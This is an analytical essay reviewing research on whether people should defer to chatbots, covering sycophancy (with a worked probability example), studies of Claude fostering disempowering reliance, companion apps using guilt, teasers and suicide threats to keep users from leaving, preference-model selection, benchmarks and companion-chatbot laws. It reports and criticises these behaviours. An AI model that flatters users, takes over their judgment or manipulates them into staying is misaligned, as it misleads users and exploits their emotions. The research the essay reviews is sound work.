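### Whether the chatbot is right more often

The best current models answer many factual questions, such as those about tax law or drug interactions, better than most of the people who ask them. Someone who trusts their own guess about a filing deadline over a good model's answer is probably making a mistake.

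That record comes from questions with answers that somebody can check. A user might ask whether to leave a secure job for a riskier one that she would find more meaningful. Part of her question is factual, such as how long her savings would last, and the chatbot may well answer that part better than she would. The rest depends on how much she minds risk and how much the work matters to her. Nobody can check the chatbot's answer to that part, so its success with tax law is very little evidence that it would answer well.

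Sharma and colleagues go further and argue that people have to discover their values for themselves, so an AI that substitutes its own judgment for theirs risks disempowering them even if it means well. This seems slightly too strong, because people often learn what they care about from others. A friend might point out to a woman that she only sounds cheerful when she talks about teaching, and a chatbot could do the same. But she still has to think the remark over and judge for herself whether it is true.

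Feelings are less clear-cut, since people do misread their own. If a man writes a furious paragraph about his brother while insisting he isn't angry with him, a chatbot that calls this anger is probably right. But he also has evidence he hasn't typed, such as how he felt when his brother last rang, so he is better placed to say whether the paragraph represents how he usually feels.

The chatbot normally hears only one side of a user's dispute with another person, as it did when it told the student that her friend was using her. Keren's *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief* helps explain what is wrong with relying on that verdict. A government can create a new reason to act, as when it orders everyone to drive on the left. An authority on what is true can only pass on good reasons it already has, and if it has none, its word gives the listener a misleading reason.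 The chatbot's only reason for its verdict was two cancelled dinners, which are a poor reason to think badly of a friend.

Verdicts like this are common in the conversations that Sharma and colleagues flagged. In 7,200 conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort users' beliefs, the most frequent subject was what somebody else was thinking or feeling. In another 7,883, users risked adopting Claude's value judgments, most often about people's character. In one group of severe cases, Claude called users' romantic partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users to leave or block them, and the users accepted this without much reasoning of their own.

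Some of those partners may have been abusive, and a person who describes violence needs a clear answer. The summaries can't show how many of the verdicts were correct, but they do show that people ask for judgment on subjects where the chatbot's good record is the weakest reason to rely on it. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate disempowerment potential, compared with under 1 per cent of those on software development.

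### "You know me better than I know myself"

Users who say a chatbot's judgment is better than their own have sometimes noticed a real advantage. A chatbot with memory can remind someone that they complained about the same manager in March, May and June, when they remember only last week. People forget things and make excuses for themselves, and a written record can correct some of that.

But nearly everything personal in the record came from the user, and people don't give a chatbot a fair sample of their lives. Suppose a woman writes to one only after quarrels with her husband. After a year it has forty accounts of quarrels and none of the evenings when they got on. If it tells her that she is unhappy in her marriage, that is an accurate summary of her messages but may be quite wrong about the marriage. She could easily take the answer as independent confirmation of what she felt after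 the quarrels, although it is based on her own accounts of them.

A description can also seem perceptive because it would fit almost anyone. Many people would feel understood by a chatbot that told them they give more than they get back. A better sign that the chatbot knows a user would be a prediction that could turn out wrong, such as that she will feel relieved rather than sad if a planned trip falls through.

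### Whether to follow whoever is right more often

An adviser with a better overall record can still be worse on a particular question. GPS chooses better routes than most drivers in a strange city, but not better than a driver who saw this morning that the bridge was closed. Users often have such information about their own lives and may not think to mention it to the chatbot.

Baril makes a different objection, that understanding one's own reasons on important matters, especially moral and religious ones, seems to be part of living well, so at least some people may do better to work these matters out for themselves. For example, a man might ask a chatbot whether to forgive his father and do what it says. Even if the advice is good, he couldn't explain his change of mind if his father asked.

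This doesn't rule out moral advice, since somebody who turns cruel when angry would do well to follow almost any calmer person until the anger passes. But it does suggest a difference between accepting a chatbot's verdict and being convinced by its reasons. Landes, Francis and Everett make this distinction in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, where they say that being convinced by a model's reasons can help people grow morally, while deferring to the model can prevent or even reverse that growth.

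In one study, participants rated human advisers as more trustworthy than chatbots but found the two equally persuasive on everyday moral dilemmas. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites another result from the same researchers, that people seldom adopted moral advice when the AI justified it badly. So people pay some attention to the reasons, but this offers limited protection against a model that can write a good justification for either side.

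### What a chatbot's agreement is worth

Sycophancy weakens the argument for deferring to a chatbot, and it is easy to underestimate how much, because the chatbot's agreement feels like confirmation.

A user answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 60 per cent of them right. An adviser who is right 80 per cent of the time answers them independently, meaning that the adviser is no more likely to go wrong on the questions the user gets wrong. Of the user's 600 correct answers, the adviser agrees with 480 (80 per cent). Of the user's 400 wrong answers, the adviser makes the same mistake on 80 (20 per cent). They therefore agree on 560 questions and are right on 480 of them:

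480 ÷ (480 + 80) = 0.857, or about 86 per cent

Now suppose that the adviser simply repeats the user's leaning three times in four, whatever the truth is, and answers independently the rest of the time. On the 750 questions where the adviser repeats the leaning, the two always agree, and they are right on 450 (60 per cent). The other 250 questions follow the earlier proportions, so both are right on 120 and both are wrong on 20. The chance that an agreed answer is right is now:

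(450 + 120) ÷ (750 + 120 + 20) = 570 ÷ 890 = 0.640, or about 64 per cent

| Out of 1,000 questions | Independent adviser | Adviser who repeats the user's leaning three times in four |
|---|---|---|
| They agree and are right | 480 | 570 |
| They agree and are wrong | 80 | 320 |
| They disagree and the adviser is right | 320 | 80 |
| They disagree and the user is right | 120 | 30 |
| Chance that an agreed answer is right | 86% | 64% |
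| Chance that the adviser is right when they disagree | 73% | 73% |
| Adviser's overall accuracy | 80% | 65% |

The user would have been right 60 per cent of the time without asking anybody, so the sycophantic adviser's agreement should raise their confidence by only four points, to 64 per cent. A user who mistakes this adviser for an independent one will feel 86 per cent sure and be wrong more than a third of the time.

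The sycophantic adviser is still right more often than the user, by 65 per cent to 60, so the opening claim of the argument for deference still holds, and the user gains slightly by following the adviser. All of the benefit comes from the 110 questions on which they disagree. This adviser's objections are as reliable as the independent adviser's, but they come a quarter as often. Users of a sycophantic chatbot should therefore take most notice when it contradicts them, although that is probably when they least want to.

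The figures also raise a problem for preemption. A user who discarded their own reasons and relied entirely on the independent adviser would be 80 per cent confident in every answer. But they should be 86 per cent confident when the adviser agrees with them and only 73 per cent when it doesn't, so their own opinion is still useful evidence. *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2016) argues that preemption causes particular trouble when a person and an authority already share a belief, and this is a simple example.

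Real chatbots don't repeat users' views at random, and even one that never flattered anyone wouldn't give an independent judgment if the user's account had misled it. A user can make the judgment somewhat more independent by asking without revealing a preference, though the way people tell a story often reveals it anyway. They could also describe a quarrel from the other person's side in a new conversation with memory turned off. If the chatbot then supports the other person, its earlier support was very weak evidence that the user was right.

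### How far real chatbots take the user's side

The best-known evidence on this comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (preprint October 2025; *Science*, March 2026). Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested 11 models and found that they endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. The tests included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The forum had decided that every one of these writers was in the wrong, but the models on average sided with the writer in 51 per cent of cases.

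The Decoder describes one of these cases, in which somebody hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The top-voted human reply explained that the lack of bins means visitors should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the writer's intention to clean up "commendable" and blamed the park. Reddit votes don't establish who was wrong, but the researchers got similar results when they used other people's judgments as the standard.

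Cheng and colleagues then tested how this affects people in three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute taken from the forum and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that did one or the other.

In the real-conflict experiment, people who used the endorsing chatbot were about 1 point more convinced that they were right, on a 7-point scale, and about half a point less willing to apologise or make changes. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes. In letters to the other person, 75 per cent of participants apologised or admitted fault after the critical replies, compared with 50 per cent after the endorsing ones. The endorsing replies also mentioned the other person and their point of view less often, which may partly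 explain the difference.

Whether people thought a human or an AI had written the reply made no detectable difference to these judgments, even though they trusted the AI less. The reply's effect was stronger among those who considered the adviser objective, and participants often described the endorsing chatbot as "fair" or "honest". In terms of the worked example, they were treating its agreement as independent.

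The experiments have two important limits. Cheng and colleagues compared endorsement with criticism and included no neutral chatbot or group that talked to nobody, so some of the difference may come from criticism making people more apologetic. And in the real conflicts, nobody knew who was at fault. Some participants presumably had behaved well and may have been right to feel more sure of it. The "dependence" in the title refers to trust and willingness to return. People rated their likelihood of returning to the endorsing chatbot about 13 per cent higher, which falls short of emotional dependence.

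### A result that experts did not expect

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, included the missing comparison. They gave 1,510 Americans ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest money, how much to give a stranger or how to estimate a tax bill. For each decision, participants said which way they were leaning, then either chose without help or first talked to a chatbot for a few minutes. The chatbot was either an ordinary one or one instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning.

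The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported the participant's leaning, and it flattered people in all 30 tasks. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, and 82 per cent predicted that talking to it would push people further in the direction they already favoured.

Instead, compared with deciding alone, talking to the ordinary chatbot brought the choices of people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together. On questions with a correct answer, it also reduced people's errors by 0.12 standard deviations. These effects are modest, but their direction is reassuring.

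The worked example suggests that this can happen because an adviser that usually repeats the user's view still improves the user's accuracy if some of what it adds is independent. Conlon and Schwardmann similarly suggest that the chatbot raised enough points people had overlooked to outweigh its flattery.

More flattery did cause harm. The chatbot with the extra instructions was 59 points more likely to raise an argument that supported the participant, and the moderating effect almost disappeared. This chatbot also increased people's certainty more than the ordinary one did and reduced their errors less, though the difference in errors wasn't always statistically significant. These results are what one would expect if people take agreement at face value.

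Participants in Cheng and colleagues' study preferred the chatbot that endorsed them, while those in Conlon and Schwardmann's found the more sycophantic version slightly less useful and enjoyable. These findings may not conflict, because the two papers made different comparisons. People can prefer endorsement to criticism and still get tired of a chatbot that praises everything.

The two results are compatible. Most people have much more pride at stake in whether they treated their sister badly than in a savings decision. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy may do more harm on questions where pride is at stake. On those questions, the chatbot also gets only one side of the story. I would rely on Conlon and Schwardmann's results for a pension decision and on Cheng and colleagues' for a family quarrel.

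### Whether people follow the advice, and whether it helps

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) tracked people for two to three weeks to find out whether they acted on a chatbot's advice. The 2,302 adults in the study were chosen to represent the British population, and each had one 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, while a randomly chosen control group talked about hobbies.

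At the follow-up, 75.6 per cent of those who had discussed a personal matter said they had followed the chatbot's advice. So did 59.5 per cent of the hobby group, which suggests that people will try many of a chatbot's suggestions whatever the subject. In the personal conversations, giving the model details about the participant, including answers to questionnaires, raised the share who followed its advice from 73.6 to 77.7 per cent. The effect is small, but a companion chatbot with a year of messages would have far more details about its user.

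People didn't become clearly more cautious as the stakes rose. More than 60 per cent reported following advice that a language model had rated as high-stakes. Luettgau and colleagues worry that people don't adjust their reliance to the possible consequences. They may be right, but few of the conversations involved very high stakes, and some high-stakes advice, such as to see a doctor about a lump, is advice everyone should follow. The researchers also used software to remove potentially harmful replies before anyone saw them, so the advice was safer to follow than it might be elsewhere.

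Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal problem felt slightly worse than those who had discussed hobbies, but by the follow-up there was no detectable difference in well-being between the groups. People who followed the advice improved more than those who didn't, but this was equally true of advice about hobbies. Perhaps people who are ready to make changes both take advice and feel better.

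The trial is good evidence that a single conversation can influence what people do, although it relied on their own unchecked reports. It is weaker evidence of deference, because someone who already meant to talk to their manager could follow GPT-4o's suggestion to do so without giving up any judgment of their own. The researchers would have had to record people's intentions beforehand, as Conlon and Schwardmann did, to distinguish deference from agreement. The finding on well-being also counts against a simple version of the argument for deference, in which following the better judge makes one's life go better. It doesn't refute the argument, because good career advice may take years to help.

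### "It wasn't me"

Some people almost immediately regret following a chatbot's advice. Sharma and colleagues describe about 50 cases in which users sent someone they were attracted to, a former partner or a relative messages that Claude had written or coached them through, then came back to the conversation upset. The paper's illustrative lines include "I regretted it instantly", "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition." Some users had been blocked or rejected, and some were crying.

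Elsewhere in the data, Claude wrote romantic messages word for word for users to send, over 50 to 100 or more exchanges. It specified the emojis, told users how many hours to wait before replying and estimated their chances of success. Users sent the messages with little or no change and came back for the next one.

A message to a former partner is supposed to tell that person what the sender thinks and feels, and the user is the authority on that. The chatbot may well write a more polished message, which seems to be a reason to defer to it. But if the message doesn't say what the user thinks and feels, it has failed at its main purpose, and "It wasn't me" describes that fault fairly exactly.

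These cases don't show that messages written by a chatbot usually go badly. People also regret messages they wrote themselves, and someone whose text from Claude got a warm reply had no reason to complain that it wasn't theirs. A few users may also have been looking for something to blame, as in "you made me do stupid things." Still, several said they had doubts before sending the message but overruled them. If they are remembering correctly, they had relevant evidence and disregarded it because they assumed the chatbot knew better.

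### When deferring is reasonable

A user who trusts a chatbot only on tax law is usually deferring sensibly. He can check the answer because the tax office publishes its rules, and a mistake will eventually come to light. The answer is also reasonably independent of his own view if he asks "can I deduct this?" and not "I can deduct this, can't I?" He could still disagree with the chatbot, and would look again if it told him that he owed £40,000 on an income of £12,000.

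Deferring to a chatbot while remaining ready to disagree with it may seem inconsistent. Keren argues that trusting someone means having a reason not to take certain precautions, so parents who fill the house with hidden cameras don't trust the babysitter. By the same reasoning, someone who checks every answer a chatbot gives isn't deferring to it.

But a person can leave most answers unchecked and still notice when something has gone wrong. Drivers who follow GPS without consulting a map still stop when it directs them into a lake. On Zagzebski's account, this readiness to stop is part of what makes deference reasonable, because deference is justified by the person's own judgment that the authority deserves to be followed. Someone who can no longer make that judgment is no longer justified in deferring.

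Each condition matters even when the others hold. The man who cancelled an operation on his chatbot's instructions was in danger because he could no longer disagree with it, even though a surgeon could have checked what it said and he may have had no leaning of his own for it to repeat.

Users can rely on other people or on later results to check a chatbot's answer. Most patients can't verify a diagnosis themselves, but another doctor can, and the results of treatment can also show whether it was right. When nobody can check the answer, as with how much a career ought to matter, a chatbot can still be useful if users ask it what they may have overlooked and then decide for themselves.

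The student's question about her friend looks like one of these, but part of it is factual, and she could ask the friend why she cancelled.

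## How chatbots respond, and what the rules require

Whether someone keeps asking a chatbot for permission depends partly on how it answers. Sharma and colleagues examined how users' requests and Claude's replies affected each other in the conversations they flagged. Where users risked adopting a false belief, Claude seldom made things up. More often, the user asked for confirmation, Claude gave it enthusiastically and the user built on it. Most of these conversations became more extreme as they went on. When users handed over decisions or value judgments, the conversations mostly stayed at the same level, with users returning for the next instruction or verdict. Asking permission to go to bed hands over a decision, so it may well become a habit without getting more extreme.

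### What users approve of

In Sharma and colleagues' set of rated conversations, those with at least moderate disempowerment potential got a higher share of thumbs up than the average. This was true for beliefs, value judgments and actions, and was consistent across subjects. Users who showed signs of having adopted a false belief also gave higher ratings than average, presumably because they didn't know it was false. Ratings were well below average when users had acted on the chatbot's advice and regretted it.

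Each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a reply that left the decision to them. Sharma and colleagues also didn't report separate ratings for authority projection or attachment, so this is only indirect evidence about people who call Claude "Daddy".

Ratings matter because developers may use them to train a preference model, the second model described earlier. It scores a chatbot's replies by how much people are likely to prefer them. Researchers can use best-of-N selection to find out what a preference model encourages. The chatbot writes N replies to the same message, the preference model scores them, and the researchers keep the highest-scoring one. The larger N is, the more the winning reply depends on the preference model and the less it depends on how the chatbot usually replies.

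Suppose, using invented figures, that 40 per cent of a chatbot's replies to some message would take a decision out of the user's hands. If the preference model always scored those replies highest, one of them would win unless all N replies happened to be of the other kind:

chance that the winner takes over the decision = 1 − 0.6^N

That chance is 40 per cent for one reply, 87 per cent for the best of four, and almost 100 per cent for the best of 32. If the preference model always scored those replies lowest, the chance would be 0.4^N, or under 3 per cent for the best of four. If its scores did not depend on who decides, the chance would stay at 40 per cent however many replies it chose from.

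Sharma and colleagues found something close to this last case. They had a model write 3,600 conversations and kept the 360 most likely to draw out disempowering replies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each, and a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers chose among them. Choosing from more replies did not much change how often the chosen reply was disempowering.

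On average, then, this preference model didn't strongly reward the kind of reply that users' ratings seem to favour, but it didn't discourage it either. If a chatbot already gave such replies, training it with this model would do little to stop them. The model could also have favoured these replies on some prompts and penalised them on others, with the two effects cancelling out in the average.

The model that judged the replies was unreliable too. It sometimes gave different verdicts on replies with no apparent difference, and sometimes on replies with identical advice because one added "but you know best". Errors like these could hide a small effect. They also show how hard the judgment is, since adding "but you know best" to an instruction doesn't do much to return the decision to the user.

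### Companions that discourage leaving

Most people end a chatbot conversation by closing the app, but some say goodbye first. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) found goodbyes in roughly 12 to 23 per cent of conversations across three chatbot datasets, and more often in longer conversations. A goodbye gives the chatbot a chance to respond before the user leaves.

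De Freitas and colleagues tested how six popular companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. In 200 conversations per app, a language model played the user for four exchanges, and the researchers then sent a goodbye. Across five of the apps, 37 per cent of the replies to the goodbye used what the researchers call emotional manipulation, with rates from 13.5 per cent on Chai to 59 per cent on PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, produced none. Most conversations contain no goodbye, so the share of all conversations that end with a manipulative reply must be far lower.

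Some of these replies were much worse than others. About a third of the manipulative ones suggested the user was leaving too soon, as in "You're leaving already?", which a friend might say innocently. About 13 per cent described holding the user back or refusing to let them go.

In an experiment, 1,161 adults talked to a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. Those who got a friendly farewell stayed for another 16 seconds and sent 0.23 more messages on average. All five manipulative replies kept people longer. The most effective was a teaser, in which the chatbot said it wanted to tell them one more thing before they left. It kept people for an average of 98 seconds, during which they sent 3.6 messages. The paper's headline figure of a 14-fold increase refers to messages, while the extra time was only about 82 seconds. The participants said goodbye because the researchers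 told them to, so they may have been in less of a hurry than people who actually needed to leave.

Enjoyment didn't explain why people stayed. The teaser made them curious, and some of the clingier or more forceful replies made them angry enough to answer back. In a sample of people who kept typing, three quarters repeated that they were leaving, and over 40 per cent were polite about it. De Freitas and colleagues found no sign that guilt kept anyone there, but participants had little reason to feel guilty about leaving a chatbot they had met only 15 minutes earlier.

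In a further experiment, 1,137 people read one of these endings and said how they would react. Compared with a neutral goodbye, the needy reply ("I exist solely for you") and the one in which the chatbot described grabbing the user's arm made people more inclined to quit the app and warn others about it. The teaser, which had kept people longest, had neither effect, so a company that relied on complaints to find problems would probably miss it.

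The longer a relationship lasts, the more a chatbot can draw on in its replies. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had begun romances with chatbots as young adults, 13 of whom also shared parts of their chats. One man told ChatGPT he was tired of studying. It replied that it wondered whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved, and he asked what was worrying it. A woman said her companion asked her repeatedly every morning whether she really loved him. Another woman's companion blocked her during arguments, and winning him back used up her free messages, so she had to pay for more.

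In the worst case, a possessive character on Character.AI threatened to kill himself when the user tried to break up with him. She knew he wasn't real, but the threat frightened her and put her off trying another relationship with a chatbot.

Some companions behaved better, or at least behaved badly less consistently. One Replika told its user that she should go out and talk to people, and that until then she would always have her companion. Chen and Hiniker can't show how common any of this is. They interviewed only 16 people, some of them found through public posts, and the participants chose which screenshots to share.

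### Design or habit

Screenshots can't confirm Chen and Hiniker's conclusion that these companions are designed to hold on to their users, because they don't show where the behaviour came from. A company may have told its model to keep people talking, or the person who wrote a character may have made him jealous. The companion who threatened suicide was a user's version of a mentally ill man from a book. The model may also have learned from fiction how lovers behave when they part, or from ratings that people like to be missed. *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships* points out, in discussing ChatGPT, that a model's behaviour comes from explicit design decisions and from how those decisions generalise, sometimes in ways nobody intended.

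Some features do show deliberate design. While one of Chen and Hiniker's participants was visiting her boyfriend, her companion sent notifications asking why she was with someone else. The company presumably chose to send notifications, but it may not have chosen the jealousy, since a model can produce a jealous sentence unprompted. Similarly, a daily message limit is a deliberate way to make money, but it doesn't show that anyone planned the arguments that used up the messages.

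De Freitas and colleagues' audit has the same gap. They say that some platforms actively exploit goodbyes, but they saw only the replies, not the instructions behind them. On Character.AI, the popular characters they talked to were written by users. A company's records of its own tests would be much better evidence of intent, especially if they showed that it had compared two versions and kept the one that made leaving harder.

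Flourish gave none of these replies when tested, which suggests that companies can avoid them. Even if nobody planned for a chatbot to make people feel guilty for leaving, a company that knows about this behaviour and doesn't change it is choosing to keep it.

### Four replies to one question

Suppose an adult types "Daddy, may I go to sleep now?" to a general-purpose assistant. The table gives four replies it could make.

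| Approach | Possible reply |
|---|---|
| Play along | "Yes, little one. Straight to bed." |
| Refuse the role | "I'm an AI, not your father. You don't need my permission to sleep." |
| Stay warm and hand the decision back | "Bed sounds like a good idea after the day you've had, but that's up to you. Sleep well." |
| Ask about the role | "Before I answer, is this a game you enjoy, or do you feel you need a yes from me?" |

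Playing along gives her what she asked for, and it probably does no harm if she is only playing. If she half believes she needs permission, the reply confirms that belief, and the relief may bring her back the next night, as in the reassurance cycle. An assistant that has always answered as "Daddy" may also do so when she asks whether she can skip her medicine.

Refusing the role is accurate and makes clear who decides. But if the assistant answered to "Daddy" yesterday, the user may feel rejected, much as other users grieved when an update made a companion colder. If she was joking, she gets an unnecessary lecture. The harm probably comes more from the sudden change than from a cool manner, since people whose chatbot was impersonal from the start fared no worse emotionally in Kirk and colleagues' trial.

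The warm reply avoids most of these problems, although it makes a game a little less fun. After thirty nights, "that's up to you" could also become part of the ritual and effectively serve as permission. A bare "that's up to you" would not help someone who struggles to start tasks, so the reply in the table also nudges her towards bed.

The assistant tries to find out what the role means to her only in the last reply, but it asks as she is trying to leave, and the reply opens much like the teaser in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment. She may also find the question intrusive or not know the answer. The assistant would do better to ask once, the next afternoon.

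The warm reply seems the best default for an adult the assistant knows little about, because it does the least damage if the assistant has misjudged her. If she has explained that this is a game and set its limits, playing along at bedtime is reasonable. Nobody has tested the four replies against one another with real users, so the ranking is based on argument and on studies of related behaviour.

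### What developers tell their models to do

OpenAI's published rules favour something like the warm reply. Its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, has a section called "Respect real-world ties". *AI Craziness Mitigation Efforts* quotes OpenAI's Jason Wolfe, who says the section is about keeping people connected to the wider world and avoiding patterns that could encourage isolation or emotional reliance. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, the rules aim to benefit users, not to increase revenue or the time people spend on the service without benefiting from it.

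Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude should give it while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support. The constitution also tells Claude never to deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks.

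Whether a person would, on reflection, endorse relying on a chatbot is a good test for the woman with ADHD who uses one to get through her morning, since she has thought about the arrangement and wants it. The test works less well for someone who is deeply dependent and sincerely approves of being so. The chatbot also has to guess what a person would endorse, often from a few lines of text.

Most measurements of emotional reliance come from OpenAI. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that an update to GPT-5 had reduced replies that broke its rules on emotional reliance by about 80 per cent in real use. In a test of more than 1,000 deliberately difficult conversations, an automated grader rated 97 per cent of the updated model's replies as following the rules, compared with 50 per cent for the August version. Clinicians who reviewed replies to difficult conversations found 42 per cent fewer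 undesirable replies from the updated model than from GPT-4o. OpenAI said it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for future models.

These are large improvements by OpenAI's own definition of a good reply. But across its mental health categories, clinicians agreed on whether a reply was desirable only 71 to 77 per cent of the time. So a score of 97 per cent means the model follows the written rules, but experts might still dispute quite a few of its replies. OpenAI didn't report whether users became any less dependent.

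OpenAI's sample reply to a user who says they prefer talking to AIs over real people shows how difficult the balance is. ChatGPT answers kindly, says it is there to add to what other people give the user, and encourages the user to connect with them. It then asks what makes talking to it feel easier. A therapist might ask this too, but it also gives the user a reason to keep talking to the chatbot.

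Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, tested OpenAI's models against the whole Model Spec and found 87 per cent compliance for GPT-5.4 Thinking and 84 per cent for GPT-5.3 Instant, up from 72 per cent for GPT-4o. They used 596 short prompts to cover 225 points in the rules, an average of fewer than three per point. This broader test is less informative about dependence, because a model could do badly in that area and still get a high overall score.

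### What the benchmarks miss

Independent researchers have tested this behaviour more directly. In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested 25 models on six behaviours that they think support people's control over their own lives. A language model wrote 500 test messages for each behaviour, and another model graded the replies. In one set, the user proposes a relationship, such as the chatbot becoming their boyfriend or financial adviser. In another, the user asks the chatbot to make an important decision, such as whether to quit a job, and says they will act on the answer.

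The average score for keeping social boundaries was 33 per cent. Claude 3.5 models scored around 90 per cent, but the later Claude 4 models scored between 12 and 24 per cent, so newer models don't reliably keep these boundaries better. On important decisions, Anthropic's models averaged 60 per cent and xAI's 18 per cent. Replies typically expressed hesitation and then recommended a course of action anyway.

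A low score isn't always a bad sign. Under the grading rules for relationships, a reply loses points if it doesn't mention the chatbot's limits and the dangers of emotional dependence. The warm answer to "Daddy, may I go to sleep now?" would lose points for leaving this out, while a cold refusal that lectures the user could get full marks. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that people disagree about which relationships are harmful, and advise developers not to treat the scores as targets.

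Each test also contains only one message from the user. A model could refuse a request to be someone's boyfriend and still drift into the role over three weeks of affectionate conversation, as happened with many of the forum members described earlier. The messages are all in English, and the newest models tested date from 2025.

In *AICompanionBench*, Ren, Ebrahimi and Ma (2026) tested how well 20 language models could spot harmful conversations, not how well companions behave. They collected screenshots of real Replika conversations from Reddit and asked the models to label 2,123 of the conversations as harmless or as one of eight kinds of harm, including control and manipulation. Accuracy ranged from 26 per cent to about 86 per cent. Even strong models had trouble identifying manipulation and wrongly flagged harmless conversations.

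Emotional dependence isn't one of the eight harms. Ren and colleagues' selection method would also tend to exclude it, because they kept only conversations that at least four of six screening models had flagged as unsafe. Those models would probably not flag a companion that tells a user "Yes, little one" every night. The accuracy figures may also be too high, because one person labelled the conversations and then revised the labels after seeing the most common answers from the 20 models that the benchmark tests.

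Researchers may also be testing a different chatbot from the one people use. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each with two ChatGPT models, using both the ordinary chat service and the API, the connection programmers use and most automated tests rely on. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much bad behaviour, such as flattery and support for delusions, through the API as in the chat service. GPT-5 was slightly worse in the chat service. When they repeated a test through the same API two months later, the result reversed.

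The study had only 14 conversations for each combination of model and service, so the exact sizes of these differences are uncertain. But a benchmark score from the API in March is still weak evidence about how the chat service will answer somebody in June. The study also didn't measure dependence. A better test of that would run for weeks on the products people use, and would include goodbyes and requests for permission.

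### What the laws require

New York's and California's laws on companion chatbots, as enacted in 2025, mainly cover disclosure and suicide. China's measures also limit the roles a chatbot may play.

| Law | In force since | Main duties | Limits on family or romantic roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's companion law | November 2025 | Detect signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer users to crisis services; tell users they are not talking to a human | None |
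| California's SB 243 | January 2026 | Disclose that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person could be misled; keep and publish a suicide protocol; remind known minors to take breaks | None, though sexual content for minors is restricted |
| China's interim measures | July 2026 | Safety assessments, age checks, a mode for minors, measures against addiction | No virtual relatives or partners for under-18s |

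New York requires the notice at the start of an interaction (but not more than once a day) and every three hours if the conversation continues. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day. California requires a reminder every three hours for users the company knows are minors, and people harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. From July 2027, companies must also report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. An earlier version of the California bill would have restricted unpredictable rewards that encourage heavy use, but legislators removed that restriction.

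These duties may help in a crisis, but they would do little about the behaviour described here. Someone who spends two minutes each night asking "Daddy" for permission to sleep will never see a three-hour reminder. They would see New York's opening notice, but many people who love or obey a chatbot already know it isn't human, and such labels made little difference in Cheng and colleagues' experiments. Neither state law expressly forbids a companion from pleading with users who are leaving. California's right to sue may not do much about the teaser either, since people hardly object to it.

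China goes further, with measures issued by five government agencies that took effect on 15 July, according to Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026). Companies may not offer virtual relatives or romantic partners to anyone under 18, and need parental consent to serve children under 14, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026). A 16-year-old in China therefore can't legally get a chatbot "Mommy" from a companion service, even if the conversation would be harmless. Macau Post Daily's *China regulates AI human-like interaction services to protect minors* (2026) reports that services for minors also can't generate content that could encourage unsafe behaviour or trigger extreme emotional reactions.

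China's rules cover services that simulate human personality to provide continuing emotional interaction, and exclude customer-service bots, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). Companies must assess a service's safety before launch, and again when it reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The mode for minors must include time limits and parental controls.

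In its summary of China's rules, Latham & Watkins lists enhanced safety guidance for older users but no ban on simulated relatives. The December 2025 draft would have banned services from imitating an older user's relatives. Singer and Sheehan (2026), in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them*, describe that draft as targeting addiction and other psychological harms. An imitation of her son could badly mislead a widow or be used to exploit her, but a ban would also have stopped a clear-headed 70-year-old from choosing a comfort available to younger adults.

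The draft also barred companies from making dependence or the replacement of social contact a design goal. That rule is easy to apply to a company that has written its goals down, but much harder to apply to a model that has learned to sound hurt when people leave, so a rule about what the chatbot does when a user says goodbye would be easier to enforce.

No published study has yet shown that any of these laws reduces dependence or submission. China's measures have been in force for less than five months. California's first reports will count crisis referrals, which could rise because more people are in trouble or because companies get better at noticing them. Researchers could learn more by repeating De Freitas and colleagues' goodbye test on the same apps before and after a rule takes effect. For the Chinese ban, they would also need to ask teenagers what they used instead, since a 16-year-old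 who loses a companion app can still treat a general-purpose assistant as a parent.
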